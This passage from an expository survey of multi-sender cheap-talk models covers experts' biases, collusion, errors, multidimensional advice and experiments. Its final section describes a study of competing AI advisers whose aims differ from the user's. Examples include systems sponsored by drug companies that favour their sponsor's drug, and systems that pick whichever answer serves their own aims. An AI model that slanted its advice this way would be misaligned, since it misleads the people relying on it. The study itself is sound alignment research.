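If the experts report simultaneously, neither can adapt to what the other has said. This matters a great deal when their biases are alike. Suppose both want a higher action, and the decision-maker always believes the lower of the two reports. If one expert is honest, the other can't raise the action by exaggerating and doesn't want to lower it, so neither gains by lying when the other tells the truth. With both experts honest, the decision-maker learns the state exactly, however large the biases are.

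This fails when the experts speak in turn, because the first can exaggerate and the second, who also wants a higher action, can repeat the exaggeration. Simultaneous reports prevent that.

The belief behind the rule is also sensible, because when two people who both want a larger budget name different figures, the larger figure is more suspect.

When two experts have opposing biases and their reports differ, the decision-maker can't tell who lied. Suppose b = 0.1, the high expert reports 0.55, and the low expert reports 0.50. If the state is 0.50, the high expert lied, and the decision-maker must avoid every action between 0.50 and 0.70 to deter the lie. If the state is 0.55, the low expert lied, and she must avoid every action between 0.35 and 0.55. To deter both lies, she has to choose an action of at most 0.35 or at least 0.70, which requires her to believe that the state is somewhere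 neither expert reported.

The model allows this because the experts never disagree in a fully revealing equilibrium, so probability theory doesn't determine what she should believe if they do. If b is at most ¼, then for every pair of conflicting reports there is an action that deters both experts. Krishna and Morgan used beliefs of this kind in a separate 2001 article about committees in the US Congress.

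They were responding to the economist Thomas Gilligan and the political scientist Keith Krehbiel, who had assumed in 1989 that a legislature learns nothing from two committee members who disagree. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) compares the two constructions. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, the decision-maker responds to disagreement by choosing ½. If the state is slightly below ½, the high expert prefers ½ to the state and would provoke a disagreement to get it. The low expert would do the same if the state were slightly above ½. The experts therefore can't reveal any state within 2b of the middle. These states form an interval of width 4b, so the loss is 4b × (4b)²/12, or 16b³/3.

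| Bias of each expert (opposing) | Full delegation to one | Capped delegation to one | Simultaneous reports, disagreement treated as uninformative | In turn, self-serving test | In turn with rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0053 | 0.0007 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 0.0427 | 0.0053 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 | 0.0833 | 0.0104 | 0 |

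If the decision-maker treats disagreement as uninformative, capped delegation is better than two experts once b exceeds 0.15, and full delegation is better than two experts once b exceeds 3/16. With more elaborate beliefs about disagreement, two experts are much better than either form of delegation. The ranking therefore depends on how she would interpret disagreement, even though the experts never disagree in equilibrium.

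### Experts who make small errors

If the experts observe the state with slight errors, honest experts will disagree all the time, so the decision-maker can no longer believe whatever she likes when they disagree. When two honest experts report 0.55 and 0.50, the state is probably near those numbers, and she can't respond as if it were 0.70.

The self-serving test is also fragile. Suppose b = 0.1, the state is 0.50, and the high expert honestly but mistakenly reports 0.51. The low expert wants 0.40. It can leave the action at 0.51 or have it moved to 0.31, and it prefers 0.31 because that is closer. In the errorless model the low expert was exactly indifferent about objecting, so a tiny error can make it object. If the decision-maker kept applying the test and this happened half the time, her loss would be about 0.02, twice the loss under full delegation.

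Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, note that Marco Battaglini had proved that no fully revealing equilibrium exists on a one-dimensional question if two experts have sufficiently large opposing biases and each occasionally observes a random value instead of the state. But Ambrus and Lu show that communication can come very close to full revelation when the range of states is large relative to the biases.

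In their method, each expert reports a different piece of the answer. For example, if the biases are 0.05 in either direction, the range from 0 to 1 can be divided into seven blocks of seven cells, with each of the 49 cells about 0.02 wide. One expert reports the cell's position within its block, from 1 to 7. The other reports the sum of that position and the block number, with the count starting again from 1 after 7. Together the two numbers identify the cell, though neither is very informative alone.

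If one expert lies while the other is honest, the decision-maker picks a cell at least six places from the true one, a distance of about 0.12. An honest report leaves the expert at most 0.06 from the action it wants, while a lie leaves it slightly more than 0.06 away. Both experts therefore tell the truth. The loss is about 0.00003, compared with 0.0025 under full delegation.

Every pair of messages corresponds to some cell, so the decision-maker never has to form an arbitrary belief. If an expert occasionally observes a completely wrong value, the decision-maker will sometimes choose a badly wrong action, but both experts still prefer honesty if such errors are rare enough. In the uniform model, this version works for biases up to 1/16. Ambrus and Lu regard it as a procedure a decision-maker could propose, since nobody would arrive at such a code by accident.

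Small errors that occur every time are harder to handle than large errors that occur rarely. Two experts who observe slightly different values near the edge of a cell may report different cells, and the combined message then indicates a value far from what either observed. Experts near an edge will therefore guess what the other has seen and adjust their reports. This shifts the edge, which affects experts a little further away, and the scheme can unravel.

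Ambrus and Lu handle this kind of error with an impartial mediator who hears both reports privately. If the reports are too far apart for both to be honest, the mediator sends the decision-maker random reports instead. The proof assumes an unlimited range of states, which makes the expected loss from being caught infinite. Under stricter assumptions about the errors, two rounds of direct conversation are enough, with one expert first announcing how to divide the range. Ambrus and Lu don't know how much a single round can achieve in general.

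More experts can also compensate for errors. Battaglini (2004), in *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts*, studies a model that allows several dimensions and finds that full revelation is never possible when experts observe with error. But the outcome approaches the ideal as their observations become more precise, or as the number of experts grows, even if each remains quite inaccurate. Rubanov (2025), in *Asymptotic full revelation in cheap talk with many senders*, constructs an equilibrium in which the remaining error shrinks exponentially with the number of experts. It still works when observations are occasionally random, and even if each expert can send only two messages. The experts' biases can be of any sign and nearly as large as the range of states.

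### Experts who collude

All these schemes assume that each expert decides alone what to report. If two experts with similar biases can agree on their reports in advance, they can exaggerate by the same amount, and the decision-maker will see perfect agreement. If both biases are 0.1, her loss is then 0.0308, the same as in one-shot talk with a single expert.

Opposing biases make collusion much harder. The high expert prefers some actions above the state, and the low expert prefers some actions below it, but there is no action that both prefer to the truth. Even side payments don't help them. If the biases are b and −b, the experts' combined loss is

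(y − θ − b)² + (y − θ + b)² = 2(y − θ)² + 2b²,

which is smallest when the action equals the state. The plan that maximises their joint benefit is to report honestly. If the biases are not equal and opposite, two experts who can pay each other behave like one expert whose bias is the average of theirs. With biases of 0.2 and −0.1, for instance, the decision-maker in effect faces a single expert with a bias of 0.05.

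### Hidden biases and second opinions

The decision-maker also needs to know which way each expert leans. If she believes the lower of two reports and one expert secretly wants a lower action, that expert can move the action down at will.

Models differ on whether a second expert still helps when biases are hidden. In a 2010 model by Li, summarised by Thordal-Le Quement in *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, each expert may be unbiased or lean either way. Two experts are always better than one in this model, since a second makes it more likely that at least one report is undistorted, and simultaneous reports usually work better than reports in turn. In Karakoç's (2022) *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, two experts each have only part of the information and may be moderately or extremely biased. A decision-maker who is worried enough about extreme bias may then do better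 to consult only one of them.

Another difficulty arises when the decision-maker can't commit to how many opinions she will seek. In Thordal-Le Quement's model, she consults experts one at a time, and each either shares her preferences or wants the highest possible action. In his introductory example, the state is −1, 0 or 1, all equally likely. Suppose nine experts in ten share her preferences, and consulting any expert is free.

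If the decision maker could commit to asking only one expert, unbiased experts would report the state exactly and biased ones would always claim 1. Her loss would be 0.142. But after hearing "1", she would like to check with another expert. A biased expert who knows that the state is −1 expects the next expert to expose that lie, so it claims 0, which she sees no need to check. This makes "0" unreliable. An equilibrium with a second consultation therefore has to use a coarser language that distinguishes only −1 from the other states, and her loss rises to 0.174.

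When most experts are biased, the exact reports are still possible with a second consultation, because a biased expert can hope that the next one will tell the same lie. The problem therefore gets worse as experts become more trustworthy. Thordal-Le Quement finds that the decision-maker can be worse off when more experts are available, when experts are honest more often, and when consultations are cheaper. An organisation could avoid this by fixing the number of opinions in advance, if it can keep to that number.

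The decision-maker may not know whether both advisers are informed. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Horner and Onuchic, 2026), a judge faces two speakers, one an expert and the other a quack who knows nothing, and has to pick out the expert. Both speakers want to be chosen, and the judge has some imperfect information of her own. There is generally an equilibrium in which the expert is honest and the judge favours the more extreme claim. Surprisingly, favouring extreme claims helps to keep the expert honest rather than encouraging exaggeration.

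### Two experts in the laboratory

Battaglini and colleagues ran an experiment with students in Hong Kong to test advice from two opposing experts. The state was a number from 0 to 100, and the experts were biased in opposite directions by 10 or 20 points. In each of 30 rounds, both experts saw the state and simultaneously sent a number to a decision-maker, who then chose an action. Other participants played the same game with a single expert. In a third version, one expert made a proposal and the other sent a comment, and the decision-maker could only accept the proposal or fall back on 50. The main experiment had 320 participants.

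The table converts the results to the scale from 0 to 1. The figures for delegation come from theory, because the experiment had no treatment in which an expert chose freely.

| Decision-maker's loss | Bias 0.1 | Bias 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One expert, observed | 0.0134 | 0.0383 |
| Two experts, observed | 0.0094 | 0.0307 |
| One expert's proposal or the fallback, observed | 0.0131 | 0.0368 |
| Best one-shot talk, theory | 0.0308 | 0.0608 |
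| Two experts, disagreement uninformative, theory | 0.0053 | 0.0427 |
| Full delegation, theory | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |
| Capped delegation, theory | 0.0087 | 0.0293 |

The loss more than tripled when the bias doubled, whereas full revelation would have made it zero at both biases. This fits the pattern Gilligan and Krehbiel predicted, though not their exact numbers. Two experts did slightly better than full delegation would do in theory, and slightly worse than capped delegation would.

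The average loss was 30% lower with a second expert at the smaller bias and 20% lower at the larger one, but neither difference was statistically significant. The test had only four observations per treatment, one for each group of participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The difference was small partly because single experts revealed far more than theory predicts, which left less for a second one to add.

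The other part is what Battaglini and colleagues call the *confusion effect*. Decision-makers usually followed a single expert's advice, but when two experts contradicted each other, they sometimes ignored both and chose 50. At the larger bias, almost 11% of actions were within half a point of 50, although the state was that close to 50 only 0.5% of the time. Disagreement was routine in the experiment, although theorists treat it as never happening in equilibrium.

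Hidden biases seem to make communication worse. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two experts with privately known biases sent simultaneous messages about a number on a line. They exaggerated from the start, and the exaggeration grew until communication broke down. The experts knew they had to exaggerate, but they responded less to their own biases and to their opponents' past behaviour than would have been best for them.

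A simple calculation suggests why exaggeration escalates. Suppose the decision-maker averages two experts' messages, and the experts want to move the action by 25 points in opposite directions. If one expert is honest, the other has to exaggerate by 50 to get the action they want. The first expert would then have to exaggerate by 100 in the other direction, and so on without limit unless the experts dislike lying.

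Minozzi and Woon (2012), in *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment*, tested whether the dislike of lying lasts. The state lay between −100 and 100, and the two experts had random biases of up to 50 points in opposite directions. Some participants read neutral instructions, while others were told they were lobbyists advising a legislator. At first, the lobbyists' exaggeration was more closely tied to their biases than the other group's was. But after 24 to 32 rounds, both groups were exaggerating persistently, and the researchers conclude that competition had crowded out the reluctance to lie.

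Competition worked better when the competitors couldn't lie about their evidence. In Wu and Ye's (2021) *Competition in Persuasion*, participants committed in advance to how they would generate a signal about the state, as in Bayesian persuasion. Two competing participants who did this publicly, one after the other, revealed more information in total than one did alone.

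## Several experts and questions with more than one dimension

When the answer to a question is a single number, two experts can only be biased in the same direction or in opposite directions. But many decisions have several parts, such as a legislature's choice of car exhaust rules, which affects both health and jobs, and experts advising on them can be biased in any number of directions. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that having more than one dimension can make full revelation easier. If the question has at least two dimensions and both experts know the answer, the decision-maker can generally learn it exactly, however large the experts' biases are.

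### Asking each expert about the other's bias

Suppose the state is a pair of numbers that can each take any value. The decision-maker's loss is the squared error on the first number plus the squared error on the second. A bias now has a direction as well as a size. Expert 1 has a bias of (0.3, 0), so it wants the first number to be 0.3 higher than she does and agrees with her about the second. Expert 2 has a bias of (0.2, 0.2), so it wants both numbers to be 0.2 higher than she does.

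The decision-maker asks expert 1 for the sum of the two numbers and expert 2 for the first number, and neither hears the other's report. She takes expert 2's report as the first number and subtracts it from expert 1's sum to get the second. The table gives the results when the state is (0.5, 0.4) and at most one expert lies.

| Reports | Action | Loss of expert 1 | Loss of expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
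| Both honest: sum 0.9, first number 0.5 | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Expert 1 says 1.0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Expert 1 says 0.8 | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Expert 2 says 0.6 | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Expert 2 says 0.4 | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.17 | 0.10 |

If expert 1 misstates the sum by e, only the second number changes, and expert 1's loss is 0.3² + e². If expert 2 misstates the first number by e, the first number rises by e and the second falls by e, so expert 2's loss is (e − 0.2)² + (e + 0.2)², or 0.08 + 2e². Both losses are smallest when e = 0, so neither expert gains by lying.

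Each expert can move the action only along a line at right angles to its own bias, and the truth is the point on that line closest to the expert's ideal action. This holds even if the bias is a hundred times larger. With a bias of (30, 0), expert 1 dislikes the truth much more, but a lie that moves the action by e raises its loss from 900 to 900 + e².

The general rule is to ask each expert how far the state lies in the direction of the *other* expert's bias. Simply asking expert 1 for the second number, on which it has no bias, and expert 2 for the first would fail. Expert 2 would overstate the first number by 0.2, because this would no longer lower the second.

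Full delegation would give her a loss of 0.09 with expert 1 and 0.08 with expert 2, compared with no loss here. This advantage comes from how she divides the question between the experts, not from keeping the final say. In the working version of the paper, Battaglini (1999) points out that each expert effectively has complete control along its own line. The outcome would be the same if she let expert 2 set the first number and expert 1 set the sum.

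In theory, the construction fails only if the biases are parallel, as they always are in one dimension. But nearly parallel biases magnify errors in the experts' reports. If the biases point 5 degrees apart, an error of 0.01 in the distance that one expert reports moves the action by about 0.11.

Battaglini's motivating example is the 1977 debate over the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. Environmentalists argued almost entirely about health and the environment, and their opponents about unemployment. His construction does the opposite, with the House asking the environmentalists about jobs and the car industry about health.

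### What the construction requires

Every pair of reports in the example corresponds to some possible state, so the decision-maker never has to interpret a disagreement. Battaglini proves that the equilibrium still holds if each expert occasionally observes a random state instead of the true one.

The experts must report simultaneously, unless their biases are at right angles. Suppose expert 1 speaks first and overstates the sum by 0.3. Expert 2's best response is to overstate the first number by 0.15, so both numbers end up 0.15 too high. Overstating the sum therefore reduces expert 1's loss from 0.09 to 0.045.

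Collusion is a limited threat because the experts have an incentive to break their agreement. Both would prefer the first number to be 0.2 too high, and they could agree to overstate the first number and the sum by 0.2 each. But if expert 1 overstates the sum by 0.2, expert 2 does better to overstate the first number by only 0.1, which raises both numbers by 0.1. Expert 1 would anticipate this and overstate the sum by 0.1, expert 2 would then reduce its exaggeration to 0.05, and so on until both told the truth. Battaglini proves more generally that, with squared losses, there is no equilibrium that both experts prefer to the truthful one. They could still collude if they could enforce their agreement, for example with side payments.

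Full revelation "however large the biases are" also requires everyone to know the exact direction of each bias, although the experts needn't know each other's preferences in full. Suppose expert 1's bias is (0.3, 0.1), but the others believe it is (0.3, 0). Expert 1 will overstate the sum by 0.1, and the second number will be 0.1 too high. The resulting loss of 0.01 is a tenth of the loss from delegating fully to this expert. If the bias grows in the same direction, the error grows in proportion and the ratio of losses stays the same. With a bias of (30, 10), the action would be off by 10.

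### Limits on the possible states

In most real decisions, only some states are possible. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, give the example of a fixed budget split among education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Under Battaglini's construction, the right-wing analyst reports the right amount for education, the left-wing analyst reports the right amount for the military, and the rest goes to healthcare. But if one of them lies, the two amounts may add up to more than the budget, and the policymaker has to decide what to believe.

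The same problem arises in the example with numbers. Suppose both numbers must lie between 0 and 1, and the state is (0.5, 0). Expert 2 reports 0.7 as the first number. Subtracting this from expert 1's sum of 0.5 gives −0.2 for the second number, which is impossible. If the decision-maker then chooses the nearest possible point, (0.7, 0), expert 2's loss falls from 0.08 to 0.04. Under this rule, expert 2 gains from such a lie only if the second number is below about 0.08, which is near one edge of the square.

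Because neither expert wants either number to be lower, the decision-maker can prevent exaggeration by asking both experts for both numbers and believing the lower report of each, as with like biases in one dimension. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that full revelation is possible on a square for biases of any size, as long as the experts don't lean in opposite directions on either number. Their proof uses a much harsher belief, that any disagreement means the state is (0, 0). The decision-maker would then choose (0, 0) even after reports of (0.50, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51), which is implausible.

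If the experts lean in opposite directions on one of the numbers, large biases can make full revelation impossible. Suppose expert 1 wants both numbers to be more than ½ higher. When the state is (0, 0), expert 1 prefers every other point in the square. To keep expert 1 from misreporting in that state, the decision-maker has to choose (0, 0) whenever expert 2 reports (0, 0) and expert 1 reports something else. But then an expert 2 who wants the first number to be slightly lower can obtain (0, 0) by reporting it when the true state is a little above it. Full revelation therefore fails, no matter how small expert 2's bias is.

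Ambrus and Takahashi find that full revelation survives arbitrarily large biases only if some possible state is the lowest in the direction of both biases, so that the decision-maker can use it to punish either expert. A corner of a square can be such a state for biases in different directions, but a disc has no corners. On a disc of radius 1, full revelation requires either that the biases point in exactly the same direction or that neither is longer than 1. When the biases are large enough and their directions rule out full revelation, more rounds of conversation don't help.

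If nearly identical observations by the two experts must lead to nearly identical actions, then no equilibrium on a disc is fully revealing, even with very small biases, unless the biases point in the same direction. But the experts can still convey some information at any size of bias, as long as their biases don't point in exactly opposite directions.

### One expert who compares issues

Even a single, extremely biased expert can be informative when a question has more than one dimension. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, study an expert whose preferences over actions are the same in every state, such as a salesperson who only wants to make a sale. Such an expert has nothing credible to say about a single issue, but can always make a credible comparison when there are two or more.

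Suppose a seller has two products, and the quality of each is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The buyer can walk away, which is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 that only the buyer knows. Without advice, the expected quality of each product is ½, so the chance of a sale is ½. If the seller says which product is better, the expected quality of that product rises to 2/3, and so does the chance of a sale. The chance would be the same if the seller claimed the worse product was better, so the seller has no reason to lie.

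The buyer's average payoff rises from 0.625 to 0.722, close to the 0.75 that full information would bring. If the seller decided, the buyer would get at most 0.667 on average, because the seller would always choose a sale. The buyer does better to take advice on which product to choose but keep the decision whether to buy.

Comparisons can be credible even if the expert cares more about one issue than another. In another example, a news network wants its audience to take two scandals seriously but gains four times as much from the first. If it simply said which scandal was worse, it would always name the first. To be credible, each message must therefore change the audience's estimate of the first scandal less than its estimate of the second. If each scandal's seriousness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, playing up the first raises the estimate of it from 0.50 to 0.56 and lowers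 the estimate of the second to 0.26. Playing up the second raises the estimate of it to 0.74 and lowers the estimate of the first to 0.44, so the network gains equally from either message.

An expert can also make finer comparisons. If its payoff is a weighted sum of the decision-maker's estimates on N issues, Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that it can reveal almost everything on every dimension except the weighted sum itself, which it would always exaggerate. With two independent issues that matter equally to the expert, each uniform between 0 and 1, it can reveal the difference between them but nothing about their overall level. This halves the decision-maker's loss, from 0.167 to 0.083. If the expert made the decision, it would choose 1 on both issues, and her loss would be 0.667.

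*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2018) gives a general test for how much such an expert can gain. The expert can obtain a given payoff higher than it would get by staying silent if some way of revealing information would guarantee at least that payoff after every message. If some messages would bring more, the expert can make them less informative until every message brings the same payoff, which removes any reason to lie.

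### Correlated issues

The salesperson is a special case, because most experts care at least a little about what is true. Levy and Razin (2007), in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, consider an expert who wants the action to be a fixed distance from the state, as in the standard model. If the issues are correlated, this expert may not tell the truth even on an issue where it agrees with the decision-maker, because information about that issue also changes her view of the others.

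Suppose the expert is biased by b on the first issue and unbiased on the second. The second issue is either 0 or 1. The first lies between 0 and 1, and averages 0.4 when the second is 0 and 0.6 when it is 1. If the expert knows that the second issue is 0 but claims it is 1, the expert loses 1 on the second issue but raises the action on the first from 0.4 to 0.6. If b is at most 2, the gain never exceeds the loss, whatever the value of the first issue. If b is above 3, the gain always exceeds the loss, and the claim is no longer credible. If the issues were unrelated, the lie would not change the action on the first issue, and the expert would be honest at any bias.

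Levy and Razin's supplement to the 2007 paper proves that, under a condition on how the issues are distributed, a sufficiently biased expert can lead the decision-maker to only a limited number of actions, apart from rare cases. In some settings that number is one, so the expert conveys nothing. Their earlier working paper, *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, went further, arguing that with a large conflict, informative equilibria depend on knife-edge assumptions. That claim seems too strong, because Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, found that an expert can credibly rank sufficiently symmetric issues, and Ambrus and Takahashi note that this result generally survives small asymmetries.

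Correlation can silence this expert but not the salesperson, even though a very large bias makes the two almost alike. They behave differently when two messages lead to equally good actions on the issue in dispute. The salesperson is indifferent between the messages and so has no reason to lie, while the other expert still has a slight preference about the remaining issue and uses it to choose. That changes which states lead to each message, and with correlated issues the two actions are then no longer equally good. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that the incentive to deviate from their equilibria shrinks to zero as an expert's preferences approach the salesperson's, so an expert with even a small dislike of lying might remain honest.

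Two experts avoid the problem if they know exactly the same things. The decision-maker already has one expert's information about the disputed dimension, so the other's report on the agreed dimension doesn't change her view of the disputed one. This protection weakens if the experts' information is imprecise. *Essays on Strategic Communication* (Habermacher, 2020) finds that the decision-maker may then be able to trust a specialist more than an expert who knows about several issues. A generalist whose information on two issues points in opposite directions is tempted to report whatever favours their own position.

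### Two dimensions in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) reduced Battaglini's idea to four equally likely states, each combining left or right with up or down. One expert, or two simultaneously, recommended an action to the decision-maker, who then chose one of four actions, each matching a state.

In one version of the preferences, when the state was left-down, expert 1 most wanted right-up, and its second choice was left-down, the correct action. If expert 2 honestly said "down", expert 1 could choose only between left-down and right-down, and it preferred left-down. Expert 1 was therefore willing to say "left", but only if it trusted expert 2 to be honest.

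The researchers compared eight games:

- **One expert or two:** decision-makers generally identified the state more often with two experts.
- **How far interests agreed:** when each expert's favourite action was always correct on its own dimension, experts mostly revealed that dimension and randomised on the other. Decision-makers followed each expert only on the dimension it revealed. Play was further from the fully revealing equilibrium when an expert's honesty depended on what the other expert did.
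- **Four messages or two:** when each expert could report only on its assigned dimension, contradictions were impossible. Decision-makers followed the reports almost every time, and experts were honest significantly more often.
- **Four states or three:** with one state removed, two reports could together point to a state that didn't exist. Experts followed the equilibrium less often. When decision-makers received such reports, they didn't respond in the way needed to deter lying.

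The last result supports Ambrus and Takahashi's doubts about equilibria that rely on strange beliefs. The games with two messages suggest limiting what each expert may talk about as a practical remedy. But the experimenters had already chosen the dimensions on which interests agreed, whereas the decision-maker in Battaglini's model has to work them out from the experts' biases.

Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested a richer version in which the state was a position on each of two circles. Since a circle has no edge, the reports could never imply an impossible state. They prove in the supplement that a fully revealing equilibrium exists if the two biases are at right angles and each is shorter than about 101 degrees. Participants reached full revelation in some settings, but decision-makers usually learned only part of the state.

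An earlier version of the study, *Communication With Multiple Senders and Multiple Dimensions*, reports that the experts' messages contained enough information for nearly full revelation, so the experts weren't the main obstacle. They exaggerated, but Vespa and Wilson found that their exaggeration followed a pattern similar to one predicted by a fully revealing equilibrium, so a decision-maker could in principle have corrected for it.

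Decision-makers used this information well when the biases made one expert clearly trustworthy. When they had to combine reports across dimensions, they tended to treat each dimension as a separate choice. In the earlier example with biases of (0.3, 0) and (0.2, 0.2), this would mean trusting expert 1 on the second number and asking expert 2 only about the first. If both numbers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, expert 2's advice is then one-shot talk with a bias of 0.2. The decision-maker would lose 0.0608 at best, although the two experts together could have revealed both numbers to her.

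## Competition among misaligned AI advisers

The designs with several experts work only if the decision-maker knows which way each expert leans and adjusts her questions or beliefs accordingly. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition between AI companies could spare her that work. In their model, every AI system on the market may have aims quite different from hers. But if her preferences are close to some weighted average of the systems' aims, she does about as well as she would with one perfectly aligned system, even if she doesn't know the weights.

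### A weighted average of the advisers' aims

Suppose there are k AI advisers. Adviser i gets a payoff Uᵢ(y, θ) when the decision-maker takes action y in state θ, and she gets u(y, θ), with all payoffs between 0 and 1. The condition is that there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|w₁U₁(y, θ) + … + wₖUₖ(y, θ) + c − u(y, θ)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. Mathematicians call the set of all such weighted averages the *convex hull* of the advisers' payoffs, so the condition says that her payoff lies within ε of the convex hull, give or take a constant.

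The main example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system prefers better treatment but also favours its sponsor's drug. Suppose three companies make one drug each, and each system's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus a bonus of 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. The average of the three payoffs is then the patient's benefit plus a constant 0.1, whichever drug the doctor picks, so the condition holds exactly, with ε = 0, although all three systems are badly biased.

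It holds only approximately once the doctor can also prescribe nothing. No company earns anything from that choice, so the average includes a bonus of 0.1 for every drug and none for prescribing nothing. Changing the weights cannot remove a preference that all the advisers share, so the smallest possible ε is 0.05.

Opposed interests are not enough either, because each system also has to care about the patient at least a little. If each system cared only about selling its sponsor's drug, the average would be the same for every drug and every patient, so it would not help identify the best drug.

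The condition holds exactly when the weighted biases add up to zero, given the squared losses of the standard model. Biases of 0.2 and −0.1 satisfy it with weights of 1/3 and 2/3, but two biases in the same direction never do. On a question with two dimensions, two advisers must be biased in exactly opposite directions to satisfy it, and Battaglini's construction fails in that case.

### Why the advisers' commitment matters

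The game starts when all the providers simultaneously commit to *conversation rules*. A rule determines how a provider's system will respond to anything the decision-maker might write, given the system's information. She sees the rules and decides how to question the systems. Chance determines the state only after these choices. She then talks to each system privately for a fixed number of rounds before acting.

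This is a model of Bayesian persuasion rather than cheap talk because each provider commits to a rule, which its system follows even in states where the provider would rather it lied. Collina and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that a company trains an AI model at great expense and then deploys it with fixed parameters.

Much of the gain comes from commitment alone. In the uniform model, an expert who could commit would choose complete honesty, so a second expert would add nothing. Competition matters when a committed adviser would still conceal something, as the drug companies' systems would. Commitment also removes the babbling problem, because the decision-maker can see when a provider switches to a candid rule and so has good reason to listen. The theorems can therefore cover every equilibrium rather than only the best one.

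The assumption that a model commits to a rule for answering is open to doubt. Users learn the rule only indirectly, from the model's reputation and past answers. Fixed parameters can also implement an opportunistic rule, under which the system works out in each conversation which answer would best serve its aims. If the system itself, rather than the company that trained it, is the strategic party, the situation is closer to cheap talk. Collina and colleagues accept that models without commitment may become more relevant as AI agents retain more memory between sessions.

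### How rivalry forces disclosure

An appendix to the paper gives an example with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, both lawyers know the truth, and the judge acquits if she is indifferent.

| Payoff | Convict the guilty | Acquit the guilty | Convict the innocent | Acquit the innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Prosecutor | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
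| Defence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The judge's payoff is always the sum of the lawyers' payoffs, so her interests are an exact combination of theirs. Suppose each lawyer ignores the other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because an uninformed judge convicts anyway. The defence says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. When the judge hears "innocent", she thinks guilt and innocence are equally likely and acquits.

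Her average payoff is 5/3, compared with 2 if she knew the truth. She would also get 5/3 by convicting everyone, so the advice doesn't improve her payoff. The condition on preferences therefore doesn't protect a decision-maker who consults several systems, each designed as if it were her only source.

When the lawyers take each other into account, the situation just described is not an equilibrium, because the prosecutor gets 2/3 in it and would get 4/3 by revealing the truth. Similar reasoning rules out every other outcome in which the judge gets less than 2. Full disclosure gives the prosecutor 4/3 and the defence 2/3, which add up to 2. If the judge gets less than 2, the two lawyers together also get less than 2, so at least one of them gets less than it would from full disclosure. That lawyer gains by disclosing everything, and the other can't prevent it, because the judge can ignore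 whatever else she hears. The judge therefore gets 2 in every equilibrium, whereas full delegation would give her 5/3 if the prosecutor decided and 4/3 if the defence did.

### Three guarantees

Collina and colleagues turn this argument into three theorems, which differ in what they assume about the decision-maker and the conversation.

The simplest guarantee applies when a single candid system could tell her enough to identify her best action given their combined information. This is possible, for example, if the system can share everything it knows. Her payoff in every equilibrium is then within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned system would give her. The factor of two arises because the proof replaces her payoff with the weighted average twice, once at the equilibrium and once at full disclosure. In the doctor's case with the option of no drug, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.1.

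A second theorem requires only a system that could help her estimate the value of each action approximately. She follows a fixed routine of reporting her honest estimates in every round and then choosing an action at random, with better-looking actions more likely. Economists call this way of choosing *quantal response* and use it to model imperfect rationality. It helps here because small differences in what she learns cause only small differences in what she does. The theorem also assumes that her information and the systems' information are substitutes, so learning one makes the other less useful.

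Each approximation makes the guarantee less precise. With ten possible actions and ε = 0, the formula requires more than 10²⁵ rounds of conversation to guarantee a payoff within 0.3 of the best possible one. Real conversations might converge far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

The third theorem is probably the closest to how organisations buy AI. The decision-maker evaluates every system, picks the one that serves her best on average, and uses only that one. Her payoff is again within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned system would provide, and the result requires no assumptions about who knows what. If she were doing worse, some provider would gain by offering the rule an aligned system would use and getting her to choose its system. Providers have this incentive because they care what she does even when she uses a rival's system.

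In this version, the decision-maker has less to do during each conversation but more to do beforehand, because she must accurately measure how well each system serves her. The system she chooses must then behave as it did when she measured it.

### Tests with prompts, films and polls

To see whether the condition is plausible, Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, score 1,000 ethical scenarios using a prompt that described an everyday person with common sense. They treated these scores as the human's preferences. Then they generated 100 rephrasings of the prompt, to represent 100 imperfect attempts at alignment, and scored the scenarios again with each. The best weighted average of the variants' scores had a squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single variant.

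For films, they compared 100 prompt variants with the average ratings of real viewers. The best weighted average of the variants reduced the error by about 71%, or 75% if the weights didn't have to add up to 1. Variants built from six distinct outlooks, such as a utilitarian's and a legal analyst's for the ethical scenarios, gave similar results.

These experiments show that a mixture of imperfect descriptions can match a set of preferences better than any single description. They provide little evidence about separately trained systems, because all 100 variants ran on the same model and share whatever mistakes come from its training. In the ethics test, that model also produced the "human" scores, so comparing the variants' answers with those scores could not reveal a shared mistake.

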